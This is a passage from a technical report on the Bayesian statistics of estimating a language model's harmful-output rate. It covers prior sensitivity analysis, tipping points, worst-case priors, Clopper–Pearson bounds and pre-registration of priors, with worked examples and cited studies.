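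Many analysts rerun the model with a few prior settings changed and call the result robust if it looks much the same. Roos, Martins and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models*, object that this practice has no rules for how to change the prior or how to judge the difference. Trying every combination of settings is not a solution either. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, gives an example whose priors contain 27 constants, so trying just two values for each would produce about 134 million combinations. He advises choosing changes that matter in theory or that answer the concerns of "a reasonable sceptic".

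For a harm rate, this means using priors that different informed parties would defend. A developer might offer a prior built from an earlier model's record, a critic might offer one built from the worst comparable system, and a statistician might prefer a default. Moving *a* from 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.55 is not a useful test, because nobody disagrees over so small a difference. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* (2025) lists the usual priors in medicine as informative, uninformative, optimistic, pessimistic and sceptical. It also reports the view that a trial is not yet conclusive if changing the prior changes its result.

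*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used this format in a study of software maintenance. In the study, 75 developers extended programs that other people had written, some with an AI assistant and some without. For the assistant's effect on completion time, the study used a neutral prior centred on zero, an optimistic one centred on −0.55 and a pessimistic one centred on +0.55. The optimistic value came from an earlier experiment that reported a 55% improvement from working directly with an assistant.

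Borg and colleagues' main analysis gave a 76% probability that developers worked faster on code that a habitual AI user had written with an assistant. The pessimistic prior lowered this to 38% or 39%, and they judged the result inconclusive. The three labels make the table easy to read, but the pessimistic prior is just the optimistic one with its sign reversed. A sceptic with other evidence might have chosen a different centre or spread.

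Recomputing rarely requires fitting the model again. As Roos and colleagues explain, the analyst can divide the old posterior by the old prior and multiply by the new one:

new posterior ∝ old posterior × new prior / old prior

With a complex model, the analyst usually has a sample of values from the old posterior and weights each value by the ratio of the new prior to the old prior. The weighted sample becomes unreliable when the new prior favours values that the sample hardly contains. For example, a posterior sample drawn under a uniform prior has few rates below one in a million, so it gives poor estimates under a prior that puts most of its probability there.

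### Comparing results by ratio

Analysts often report the change in an estimate as a difference, which hides most of the disagreement when harm is rare. Suppose three priors give mean rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The second estimate is 0.099 percentage points below the first, and the third is 0.09999 percentage points below the first. These differences are almost equal, although the third estimate is one-hundredth of the second.

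Dividing one estimate by the other gives factors of 100 and 10,000. The expected number of harmful outputs differs by the same factors, whatever the amount of use. When two priors have equal weight, clean outputs shrink the difference between the posterior means but, as shown earlier, leave their ratio unchanged. The difference therefore gives a false impression of agreement.

Analysts should report an absolute figure alongside a ratio, because a tenfold disagreement between rates of 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 billion may not matter for a system that will produce only 100,000 outputs. Ratios also fail when an estimate is exactly zero, which can happen with the upper bound under a spike-and-slab prior. In that case the analyst can compare the probabilities of at least one harmful output in a stated period of use.

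### Small changes to the prior

Instead of choosing alternatives by hand, an analyst can measure how strongly the posterior responds to small changes in the prior. Roos and colleagues call this local sensitivity, in contrast to a global analysis, which finds the range of results over every prior in a set. They compare distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

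H(p, q) = √(1 − ∫ √(p(θ) · q(θ)) dθ)

Their method fixes a small distance and finds the priors in the same family at that distance from the original. For each, it divides the distance between the two posteriors by the distance between the two priors, and it reports the largest ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the data have brought the two analyses closer together. They call a ratio above 1, where the posteriors are further apart than the priors, super-sensitivity. In one of their models, the ratio was 0.355 for one component and 1.568 for another.

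When a harm test finds no harmful outputs, the posteriors from two priors can be further apart than the priors themselves. The Hellinger distance between the uniform and Jeffreys priors is 0.21. After 1,000 outputs with none harmful, the distance between their posteriors is 0.28. If three of the 1,000 are harmful, it is 0.10. Roos and colleagues convert such distances to a more familiar scale, the gap between the centres of two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the test with no harmful outputs widens the gap from 0.60 to 0.81.

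The ratio depends heavily on the direction of the change. For a small change in the *a* of the Jeffreys prior, the ratio after 1,000 outputs is 1.22 if none is harmful, 0.53 if one is and 0.17 if ten are. For a small change in *b*, the ratio when none is harmful is only about 0.0004, because the 1,000 harmless outputs far outweigh *b*. An analyst who varied *b* alone would conclude that the prior hardly mattered. Taking the largest ratio over all directions prevents this mistake.

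The Hellinger distance is the same whether the analyst works with the rate or its log-odds, which is useful when some priors are Beta distributions on the rate and others are normal distributions on the log-odds. But it measures the change in the whole distribution, and a release decision may depend on one bound. If that bound lies just below the limit, a change that produces only a small distance could still move it above the limit.

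### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose an automatic check that raises the prior density to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For a Beta prior the result is another Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

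Analysts can raise the prior to a power and see how the posterior changes, then do the same with the likelihood, the probability of the data at each possible rate. In a harm test, squaring the likelihood has the same effect as counting every output twice. Comparing the two changes in the posterior shows whether the prior or the data has more influence on the result.

One of their examples closely resembles a harm test. A researcher believes that a rate is near 1 in 1,000 and then makes 100 observations in a new population, all negative. If she expresses her belief as a Beta(1, 999) prior, her posterior mean is 909 per million. Squaring the prior lowers the mean to 477, while squaring the likelihood lowers it only to 833. When a result responds strongly to the prior but weakly to the data, Kallioinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain too little information. When it responds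 strongly to both, they suspect that the prior and the data conflict.

Their software measures how fast the posterior moves as the power changes, and treats a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles. In a regression that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, the wrist coefficient had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the data. Wrist size varies much less than the other measurements, so a prior that was vague for them was unintentionally strong for it. After the team rescaled the priors, the wrist coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity warning disappeared.

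The power-scaling check can miss serious sensitivity to default priors on a harm rate. The uniform prior has a constant density, so raising it to a power leaves the prior unchanged and the check shows no sensitivity. Yet replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior halves the posterior mean after a clean test. Power-scaling does change the Jeffreys prior, but raising it to the power 2 produces the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), which has no proper posterior after a clean test.

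An analyst could therefore remove the alert by switching from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform, but the estimate would still depend just as much on which of the two was used. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the alerts stop. They also say that if a prior was deliberately chosen to express knowledge, changing it after an alert may be wrong. If there is no alert, that only means that the kind of change tested had little effect.

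When a hierarchical model is used for a test with many prompts, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, such as those on the typical rate and on the spread between prompts. Scaling the distribution of the prompts' rates as well would change the model twice. Scaling the likelihood is like collecting more outputs from each prompt, so it cannot show the effect of testing more prompts.

### Finding the prior that reverses the verdict

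In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst finds the prior at which the conclusion changes, and readers judge whether someone could reasonably hold that prior. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes a family of such methods. *Bayesian additional evidence for decision making under small sample uncertainty* (2021) fixes the prior's spread and moves its mean until the conclusion changes.

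Suppose a developer may release a system only if the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is below 0.2%, and a test of 1,000 outputs finds no harm. Take the priors Beta(a, 1), which include the uniform prior at *a* = 1. The posterior is Beta(a, 1001), and the system passes if

Pr(θ > 0.002) < 0.05

Solving this numerically gives a tipping point of *a* = 0.534. The system passes only if *a* is below this value. Under a Beta(a, 1) prior, the probability that the rate is below some value x is x^a, so the table can also show each prior's probability that the rate is below the limit.

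| Value of *a* | Prior probability of a rate below 0.2% | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.299% | Fail |
| 0.75 | 0.9% | 0.248% | Fail |
| 0.534 | 3.6% | 0.200% | Tipping point |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.192% | Pass |
| 0.25 | 21% | 0.121% | Pass |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.058% | Pass |

Within this family, the developer needs a prior that gives at least a 3.6% probability to rates below the limit. Many reviewers would accept this modest requirement for a system close to release. But the tipping point lies between two standard defaults, *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, so reporting only one of them would hide that the verdict depends on the choice.

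A single harmful output would remove that dependence. The posterior would be Beta(a + 1, 1000), whose upper bound is at least 0.299% however small *a* is, so the system would not pass under any prior in the family.

The tipping point also depends on which feature of the prior the analyst varies. If she keeps *a* at 1 and raises *b*, the system passes once *b* reaches about 496. *Reverse-Bayes methods* recommends expressing a tipping point as the size of an equivalent earlier study, which here would be roughly 500 clean outputs. A reviewer can ask whether the developer has that many relevant outputs from earlier work. If not, the developer can test 496 more outputs, and if they are all clean, the system will pass under the uniform prior too.

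Mixture priors give a third kind of tipping point. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (2021) identifies the smallest weight on an informative component that would make a treatment's benefit convincing. With the earlier mixture of an informative Beta(1, 9999) component and a uniform component, the system passes the harm test if the informative component has a prior weight of at least 0.19%. If Beta(1, 99) replaces the uniform component, the required weight rises to 11%.

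The 0.19% is so low because the clean test almost rules out the high rates that the uniform component favours. A developer could quote it to claim that only an extreme sceptic would block the release, but the figure alone doesn't show that. A tipping point is meaningful only if the analyst also states what she held fixed and why.

### What the guidelines ask for

Kruschke's guidelines divide a Bayesian report into six steps: explaining the model and its prior, reporting the details of the computation, describing the posterior, stating any decision and its criteria, reporting a sensitivity analysis, and making the work reproducible. He wants reports to justify the prior as well as give its formula, and he recommends simulating data from the prior to check that the simulated data look plausible.

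How to check sensitivity depends on the kind of prior. An analyst who meant the prior to be vague should show that other vague priors give similar results. The uniform and Jeffreys priors do not when a test finds no harmful output. An analyst who used earlier evidence should show the result from a vague prior or from differently informed priors. An analyst who used a default prior should vary its settings and consider whether the resulting priors resemble any that real evidence would support. In each case, Kruschke asks for a table of the posterior's centre and credible interval under every prior, and a statement of whether any decision changes.

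For analyses that test an exact value, such as a harm rate of zero, he also requires the analyst to report the Bayes factor along with the smallest prior probability that would make the hypothesis convincing. After 1,000 clean outputs, a spike at zero reaches a posterior probability of 95% if the slab is uniform and the spike's prior probability is at least 1.9%. With a Beta(1, 999) slab, the spike's prior probability must be at least about 90%.

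The US drug regulator, the FDA, asks for similar checks in its non-binding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft asks trial sponsors to specify the prior explicitly, justify the earlier data they use and report how the results change under other assumptions, according to *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026).

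### How often researchers comply

Published analyses often fall short of these standards. Kruschke cites reviews from four fields, including one of 17 articles on medical devices, in which 24% fully reported the prior and 18% reported a sensitivity analysis. Weru and colleagues examined 37 mid-stage clinical trials that used outside data or shared data between treatment groups. *Joint modelling of longitudinal data* (2025) covers 26 Bayesian studies that model several repeated measurements together.

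| Articles reviewed | Number | Specified the prior | Reported a sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 17 | 24% | 18% |
| Comparisons of several treatments | 34 | 53% | 12% |
| Psychology | 99 | 44% | 12% |
| Epidemiology | 70 | 53% | 6% |
| Mid-stage trials that borrow data | 37 | 57% | 30% |
| Joint models of repeated measurements | 26 | not counted | 50% |

The reviews cover different fields and use somewhat different criteria, so the higher figures in the last two rows do not establish a trend. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) reports progress in describing priors. It found unclear descriptions in 14% of late-stage trials, whereas an earlier review found no information on the priors in 33%.

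The trials that Weru and colleagues reviewed most closely resemble a developer's use of data from earlier models, and many of the reports did not justify the setting that controls how much the borrowed data count. Of the 12 trials that used a fixed discount, only four explained how they chose it. None of these reviews covers AI evaluation. In that field, Kher and colleagues compared five priors, which shows that an evaluator can publish results under several priors without much difficulty.

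### A model results table

The table below reports the test of 1,000 clean outputs against the 0.2% limit. The earlier model and the comparable system in the table are invented. Each alternative has a stated reason, and the last row keeps the main prior but changes an assumption about the judge.

| Analysis | Reason for including it | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Bound relative to main | Below 0.2%? |
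|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main: Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Common default | 0.050% | 0.192% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Agrees closely with the rule of three | 0.100% | 0.299% | 1.6 | No |
| Developer's prior, Beta(2.5, 9998.5) | Earlier model had 20 harmful outputs in 100,000, counted at one tenth | 0.023% | 0.050% | 0.26 | Yes |
| Critic's prior, Beta(5.5, 995.5) | Comparable system had 5 harmful outputs in 1,000, counted in full | 0.275% | 0.491% | 2.6 | No |
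| Jeffreys, judge catches 56% of harmful outputs | Possible missed harm | 0.089% | 0.341% | 1.8 | No |

The developer's and critic's priors give bounds that differ by a factor of about ten, and the clean test cannot show which of the two earlier systems is the better guide. A report should include this in its main text, next to the headline result, and give the tipping point and the raw counts. *A practical guide to adopting Bayesian analyses in clinical research* (2023) likewise advises researchers to report the results from every prior they tried, from sceptical to optimistic.

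### What agreement between priors can hide

The developer in this example could have produced a reassuring table by listing only the Jeffreys prior, Kerman's neutral prior and Beta(0.25, 1). Their bounds are 0.192%, 0.147% and 0.121%, so the system passes under all three. A critic could list only the uniform prior, Beta(0.75, 1) and the prior based on the comparable system, and the system would fail under all three. Someone could defend the priors in either list, but each list alone would hide how much the verdict depends on the choice of prior.

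A list of priors can also be too narrow by accident and fail to reveal that some results depend on the prior. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) classified 35 trials by whether they supported an effect, supported no effect or were inconclusive. Three normal priors with different spreads gave the same classification for every trial, but a Cauchy prior, which has a different shape, changed the classification of three trials. All three were borderline, and none moved from support for an effect to support for no effect.

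Reporting guidelines offer limited protection against a developer who deliberately selects which priors to report. Kruschke says his guidelines assume a researcher who is forthright about all the relevant data and analyses, and that he did not design them to prevent questionable practices. A reader who sees four priors in a table cannot tell whether the developer tried others and left them out. Selection is harder if a critic supplies some of the alternative priors, or if the developer fixes the list before the test.

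A prior sensitivity analysis does not detect errors from other sources, even if its list of priors is complete. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs as harmful. The posterior mean is 5.04% under the Jeffreys prior and 5.09% under the uniform prior, and almost any reasonable prior would give a similar estimate. But if the judge had the 4.5% false-alarm rate of the moderation tool described earlier, about 45 of the 50 flags could be false alarms, and changing the prior would not reveal this.

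Dependence between outputs can make the upper bound too low under every prior. If the 1,000 clean outputs came from ten prompts and carried only as much information as ten independent outputs, the Jeffreys bound would be about 17% instead of 0.192%, and the uniform bound about 24% instead of 0.299%. These are increases by factors of about 90 and 80, whereas switching between the two priors changes the original bound by a factor of 1.6. An analyst should therefore vary the judge, the prompts and the assumed dependence as well as the prior, and report all the results in the same table.

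## Taking the worst case over a set of priors

An analyst can write down the few things she is willing to assert about the harm rate, consider every prior that agrees with them, and report the least favourable result. This set of priors is usually infinite, whereas a table of alternative priors covers only those that somebody chose to list. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference as finding the lowest posterior confidence in a claim, across all priors in the set, after n tests without failure.

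The method comes from software reliability. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that assessors can rarely justify a complete prior distribution but can more easily defend a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Filling in the rest of the distribution with a convenient curve adds assumptions that nobody has argued for.

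### Finding the least favourable prior

Suppose an assessor asserts only that there is a w = 50% chance that the harm rate is at most ε = 1 in 10,000. She wants to claim that the rate is at most L = 1 in 500, and a test of 1,000 outputs finds no harm.

A system with rate θ passes a clean test, one with no harmful output among n outputs, with probability (1 − θ)^n, which falls as θ rises. Let G be the prior probability that the rate is at most L and the test is clean, and H the prior probability that the rate is above L and the test is clean. After a clean test, the posterior confidence that the rate is at most L is G / (G + H), so the least favourable prior makes G as small and H as large as the assertion allows.

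The probability w has to lie between 0 and ε. Wherever it lies in that range it supports the claim, and it supports it least at ε, where a clean test is least likely. The other 1 − w has to lie above ε. Any of it between ε and L would also support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. It puts all of it just above L, where it counts against the claim and a clean test is still as likely as possible. The guaranteed confidence is therefore

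w(1 − ε)^n / [w(1 − ε)^n + (1 − w)(1 − L)^n]

With the assessor's numbers, (1 − ε)^n is 0.905 and (1 − L)^n is 0.135, so the guaranteed confidence is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.135), or 87%. Solving for n gives the number of clean outputs needed for any confidence c:

n = log[c(1 − w) / ((1 − c)w)] / log[(1 − ε) / (1 − L)]

For 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,550.

Nobody believes that the rate must take one of two values, and Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior does not itself represent the assessor's beliefs. Her beliefs are the constraints that define the set of priors, and the worst prior is the most pessimistic prior that satisfies them.

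The guarantee therefore depends on the assertion. If the assessor had asserted 90% instead of 50%, the same test would guarantee 98% confidence, and if she had asserted 10%, it would guarantee 43%. The uniform prior gives 86.5%, slightly below the worst case for the 50% assertion, because it is outside the set. It assigns a probability of only 0.01% to rates below 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants a favourable result can no longer get it by adjusting the shape of the prior, but can still overstate w or understate ε. Both numbers have a plain meaning, so a reviewer can ask what evidence supports them.

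### When the claim is as tight as the belief

Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the same figure as in her assertion. The worst prior puts half its probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other half just above. Clean outputs are equally likely under both, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 50% even after a million of them.

For a tighter limit, such as 1 in 100,000, the guarantee is zero. The stated belief allows a prior that puts all its probability above that limit, and no test result can make a rate probable if the prior rules it out. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the stated belief gives no reason to trust a lower rate.

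A weakness of taking the worst case is that it includes priors that fit the data badly. For example, a prior with all its probability near a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a million clean outputs a probability of about 4 in 10^44. A predictive check would reject that prior, but applying Bayes' theorem to each prior separately would not, because it only compares the rates within that prior.

The assessor can raise the guaranteed confidence by making her prior more specific, if she has evidence to support it. Suppose that, of the original 50%, she assigns 10 percentage points to rates of at most 1 in 100,000. After 30,000 clean outputs, the guaranteed confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 rises from 50% to 79%.

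### Each claim has its own worst prior

Salako and Muhammad give the general solution for a different claim, that a system will operate without failure on its next m demands. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and states the probability that the rate lies in each. Salako and Muhammad prove that for every prior consistent with those probabilities, there is another that puts each interval's probability at a single point and gives exactly the same posterior probability of failure-free operation. This holds because the average of a continuous function over an interval equals its value at some point in that interval. Finding the worst prior then only requires choosing the point in each interval.

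After a clean test, the positions depend on one critical rate. Lumps in intervals below that rate sit at the top of their intervals, lumps in intervals above it sit at the bottom, and the lump whose interval contains the critical rate sits at that rate. The critical rate balances two effects of a higher rate, which makes future failures more likely but also makes the clean test less likely and so gets less weight in the posterior.

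The worst prior therefore depends on the claim. The table uses the same 1,000 clean outputs and the assessor's original assertion that there is a 50% chance the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In every row, the prior puts half its probability on a rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Quantity reported | Where the worst prior puts the other half | Worst case | Result under the prior from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
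| Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 500 | Just above 1 in 500 | 87% | 87% |
| Mean harm rate | About 1 in 730 | 378 per million | 347 per million |
| Probability of no harm in the next 1,000 outputs | About 1 in 1,020 | 75% | 80% |

An assessor who found the worst prior for the first claim and reused it for the others would report results that are too favourable. Using the prior that gives the highest mean to assess the first claim would be a much worse mistake, because both of that prior's lumps lie below 1 in 500 and the confidence in the claim would come out at 100%. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind always make results too optimistic. An assessor who describes a prior as conservative should therefore state which claim it is conservative for.

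None of these guarantees extends to a million future outputs. The assertion allows a harmful output rate of 1 in 10,000, so the guaranteed probability of a run that long with no harmful output is practically zero. If the assessor can also justify a nonzero probability that the system never produces harmful output, the guaranteed probability stays above zero for a run of any length.

Taking the worst case can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands required, even when the assessor starts from a familiar prior. Salako and Muhammad consider a claim of about 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Under the uniform prior, this claim requires 4,602 demands without failure. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst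 prior with these three probabilities requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many. The difference shows how much the original claim depended on the smooth shape of the uniform prior. With more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the result from the full prior.

If one of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, the guaranteed confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 500 falls from 87% to zero. The assertion allows a prior that puts its favourable half at a rate of exactly zero. The harmful output rules out that rate, so only the unfavourable half remains. For claims about future operation, Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who has seen both successes and failures needs at least three intervals to get a guarantee above zero.

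Zhao and colleagues handle failures by adding a floor, the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. A vehicle's failure rate, for example, can't be zero because a tyre can always burst. If the assessor in the harm example is certain that the rate is at least 1 in a million, one harmful output in 1,000 leaves a guarantee of 0.4%. She would need about 3,750 more clean outputs to return to 87%.

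### What the vehicle studies found

Zhao and colleagues use autonomous vehicles as their main worked example. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. In a widely cited study, the RAND Corporation calculated, without a prior, that an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

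Zhao and colleagues suppose that the manufacturer aimed for a rate a hundred times lower than the human rate. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the vehicle meets this goal, she needs only 69 million miles of testing under the worst-case prior. If she is 10% confident, she needs 476 million. The conservative method can therefore require less or more testing than a method without a prior, depending on how strong the earlier evidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means.

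The advantage disappears once accidents occur. With 43 fatalities, supporting a rate 20% below the human one takes about 5 billion miles under the RAND method, 6.4 billion under a uniform prior, and 79 billion in the worst case, even with 90% prior confidence.

The same study covers a change of software version, which resembles replacing one language model with another. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is fairly confident that version B is no worse. To support the same claim, version B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own if that confidence is 99%, and about 170 million if it is 80%. The second figure is far more than version A needed, partly because the assessor had strong direct evidence about version A's design but has only the comparison for version B.

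Beyond a certain point, more clean driving by version A increases the requirement for version B. The set contains priors under which version A is almost perfect and version B is just over the limit. Every clean mile by version A makes that combination more probable relative to the others, so a small doubt about the comparison can grow into a large one. A developer with an excellent safety record for an old model still has to justify claiming that the new one is no worse.

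### Popov's objection to a single rate

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises all these calculations for using one failure rate for every mile. Accidents are more likely in some weather and traffic than in others, so a long accident-free record on quiet motorways may be a poor guide to city driving. He argues that predictions from a single-rate model, including those from conservative Bayesian inference, can therefore be optimistic. Taking the worst case over priors for the rate does not correct for variation that the model leaves out.

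His alternative gives each operating condition its own accident rate and treats the share of driving in each condition as uncertain too. In examples he constructed, the predicted accident rate could rise above its prior value even though the vehicle had no accidents.

For example, suppose only difficult prompts ever lead to harm. An analyst expects them to make up 10% of use, with a Beta(1, 9) prior, and expects 1% of the responses to them to be harmful, with a Beta(1, 99) prior, so her prior mean for the overall harm rate is 0.1%. She then samples 100 real queries and finds that 50 are difficult, though all 100 outputs are harmless. The estimated harm rate on difficult prompts falls to 0.67%, but their estimated share of use rises to 46%. The estimated overall rate therefore triples to 0.31%, whereas a model with one harm rate for all prompts would have lowered it.

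The objection is weaker if the evaluator draws every test prompt at random from real use, because the binomial formula then applies to the average rate. Popov replies that similarity between test and future conditions is a strong assumption, hard to justify and even harder to enforce. It is especially doubtful for a pre-release test, because the developer has to choose the prompts before there are any users. The evaluator could apply the two-point calculation to each type of prompt separately, but ten types would require about 15,500 clean outputs instead of 1,550.

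Taking the worst case over priors also assumes that outputs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to test outcomes that may be correlated, and finds that the worst prior then depends on both the number of failures and whether they occurred in succession. According to Salako and Muhammad, such work has shown that small departures from independence can significantly change conservative results.

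### Reporting a range instead of the worst case

Other methods use sets of priors but report more than the worst value. Robust Bayesian analysis calculates the highest and lowest posterior results over the set and uses the gap between them to measure sensitivity to the prior. Imprecise probability treats the whole range as the statement of belief. Conservatism, as Salako and Muhammad define it, requires only that the worst value be acceptable.

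The difference matters most when the guarantee is weak. In the two-point example, the confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 500 ranges from 87% to 100% over the set of priors, and a conservative assessor reports 87%. For a claimed limit of 1 in 100,000, it ranges from 0% to 100%. A reader who saw only the 0% might take it as evidence against the claim, but the full range shows that the assertion and the test together are not enough to determine whether the claim is true.

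Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply imprecise probability to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method, HIP-LLM, is a hierarchical model of success rates on related tasks. Four numbers set the priors on the average rate and on how tightly the separate rates cluster around it. The assessor gives an interval for each number, and the method reports the resulting range of posteriors.

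These intervals can allow priors that don't match the assessor's belief. In one example, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express this as a Beta(a, b) prior with *a* between 8 and 18 and *b* between 2 and 4. Those intervals also allow *a* = 8 with *b* = 4, which gives a mean of 0.67, below the range the assessor expects.

They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two programming benchmarks and two reading comprehension benchmarks. They also ran simulations in which they knew the true overall success rate, 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct mix of tasks, the posterior median ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% across the set of priors. The widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, compared with 54.9% to 60.6% under separate uniform priors. Using the set of priors therefore widened the interval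 from 5.7 to 6.5 percentage points.

The mix of tasks mattered far more for some models. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Raising the harder benchmark's weight from 10% to 90% would lower the model's average from about 87% to 59%. This supports Popov's point that conditions of use can matter more than the prior when failures are common.

These narrow ranges do not carry over to rare harm, which the experiments did not cover. After 1,000 clean outputs, the set of Beta(a, 1) priors with *a* between 0.1 and 1 gives mean harm rates from 0.01% to 0.10%, a factor of ten. HIP-LLM's sets also contain only priors of a particular mathematical form, whereas the two-point calculation allows any shape. The software tries only some of the priors in each set, using 160 settings per group of tasks in the main experiments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues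 suggest using the lower end of the range of medians as a worst case for cautious decisions, but a prior of another shape could give a lower value.

### A bound that needs no prior

The Clopper–Pearson limit, the exact version of the rule of three, requires no prior. After 1,000 clean outputs, it bounds the rate of harmful output at 1 in 500 with 86.5% confidence, almost the same as the assessor's 87%. However, the 86.5% is a confidence level, while the 87% is a posterior probability that holds only for someone who accepts the 50% assertion.

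*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. The intervals are two-sided, so they split the permitted 5% error between the two ends. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for a one-sided limit.

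Nazeri and colleagues gave each run a budget of 1,000 tokens, which by this formula allowed between 11 and about 95 complete answers. None was harmful, and the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The lower limit was always zero, since a sample with no harmful answers cannot exclude a rate of zero. They therefore computed a separate lower limit by searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities. For one request about making a bomb, that limit was about 6 in 10 million, while the upper limit from sampling was 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher. Without a prior or a larger sample, the true rate could lie anywhere between the two.

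The next table shows what an assessor gives up by ignoring earlier evidence, measured in the clean outputs needed for 95% confidence in various upper limits on the harmful-output rate. It compares the number needed without a prior to the worst-case number for an assessor who is already 50% or 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Claimed limit on the rate | Clopper–Pearson, no prior | Worst case, 50% belief | Worst case, 90% belief |
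|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 1,549 | 393 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,270 | 830 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 | 29,440 | 7,472 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Never | Never |

An assessor who can justify the 90% belief needs about a quarter as many outputs for the first two claims and half as many for the third. The 50% belief does not reduce the number. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, only the method without a prior can reach 95% confidence, because its confidence does not depend on an asserted prior belief.

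Ignoring earlier evidence can also make a result too favourable. Even if a closely related system produced five harmful outputs in 1,000, the Clopper–Pearson limit for a new system that produced none in its test is still 0.3%. A developer might therefore prefer an informative prior if its record is good and a method without a prior if its record is bad.

Avoiding a prior also does not prevent selective choice elsewhere in the analysis. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) considers a developer who tries many prompts for a language model that screens malicious inputs, then picks one that appears safe. With enough candidates, some will look safe by luck. The paper uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits and divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and 1,000 tests without a failure for the chosen one, this correction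 raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. The correction protects against luck only if the developer counts every candidate tried.

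## Fixing the prior in advance

An analyst can limit selective choice by recording the prior, and the rest of the analysis, before anyone sees the test results. Researchers call this pre-registration when they deposit the record where others can check it later. Pre-registration stops an analyst from fitting the prior to the result, but the prior may still be a poor one. It also protects the estimate very little if the analyst can still choose among prompts, judges or test runs afterwards.

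### What a free choice of prior is worth

As shown earlier, a system with no harmful outputs in 1,000 has an upper bound of 0.19% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.30% under the uniform prior, so it meets a 0.2% limit only under the Jeffreys prior. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.2% should not pass, but it has a 13.5% chance (0.998^1000) of producing no harmful outputs in the test. An analyst who can switch to the Jeffreys prior after seeing that result will therefore pass the system 13.5% of the time, while an analyst committed to the uniform prior will never pass it.

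A critic can exploit the same freedom by insisting on the uniform prior after the test. A system with a true rate of 1 harmful output in 10,000 is well below the limit and has a 90% chance of producing no harmful outputs in a test of 1,000. It would still fail under the uniform prior, as would any system tested on 1,000 outputs, however safe it is.

Registration alone would not remove the 13.5%, because a developer who registered the Jeffreys prior would pass the system just as often. Under each of these priors, the bound rises with the number of harmful outputs, so the system passes only up to some maximum count. If it passes under any of the priors, it also passes under the one with the highest maximum. Choosing from a short list after the test therefore makes a pass no more likely than registering the most lenient prior on the list.

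The freedom to choose a prior gives an analyst much more influence over the result if they can write a new one after seeing the count. The table shows the smallest *b* for which a Beta(1, b) prior gives an upper bound below 0.2%.

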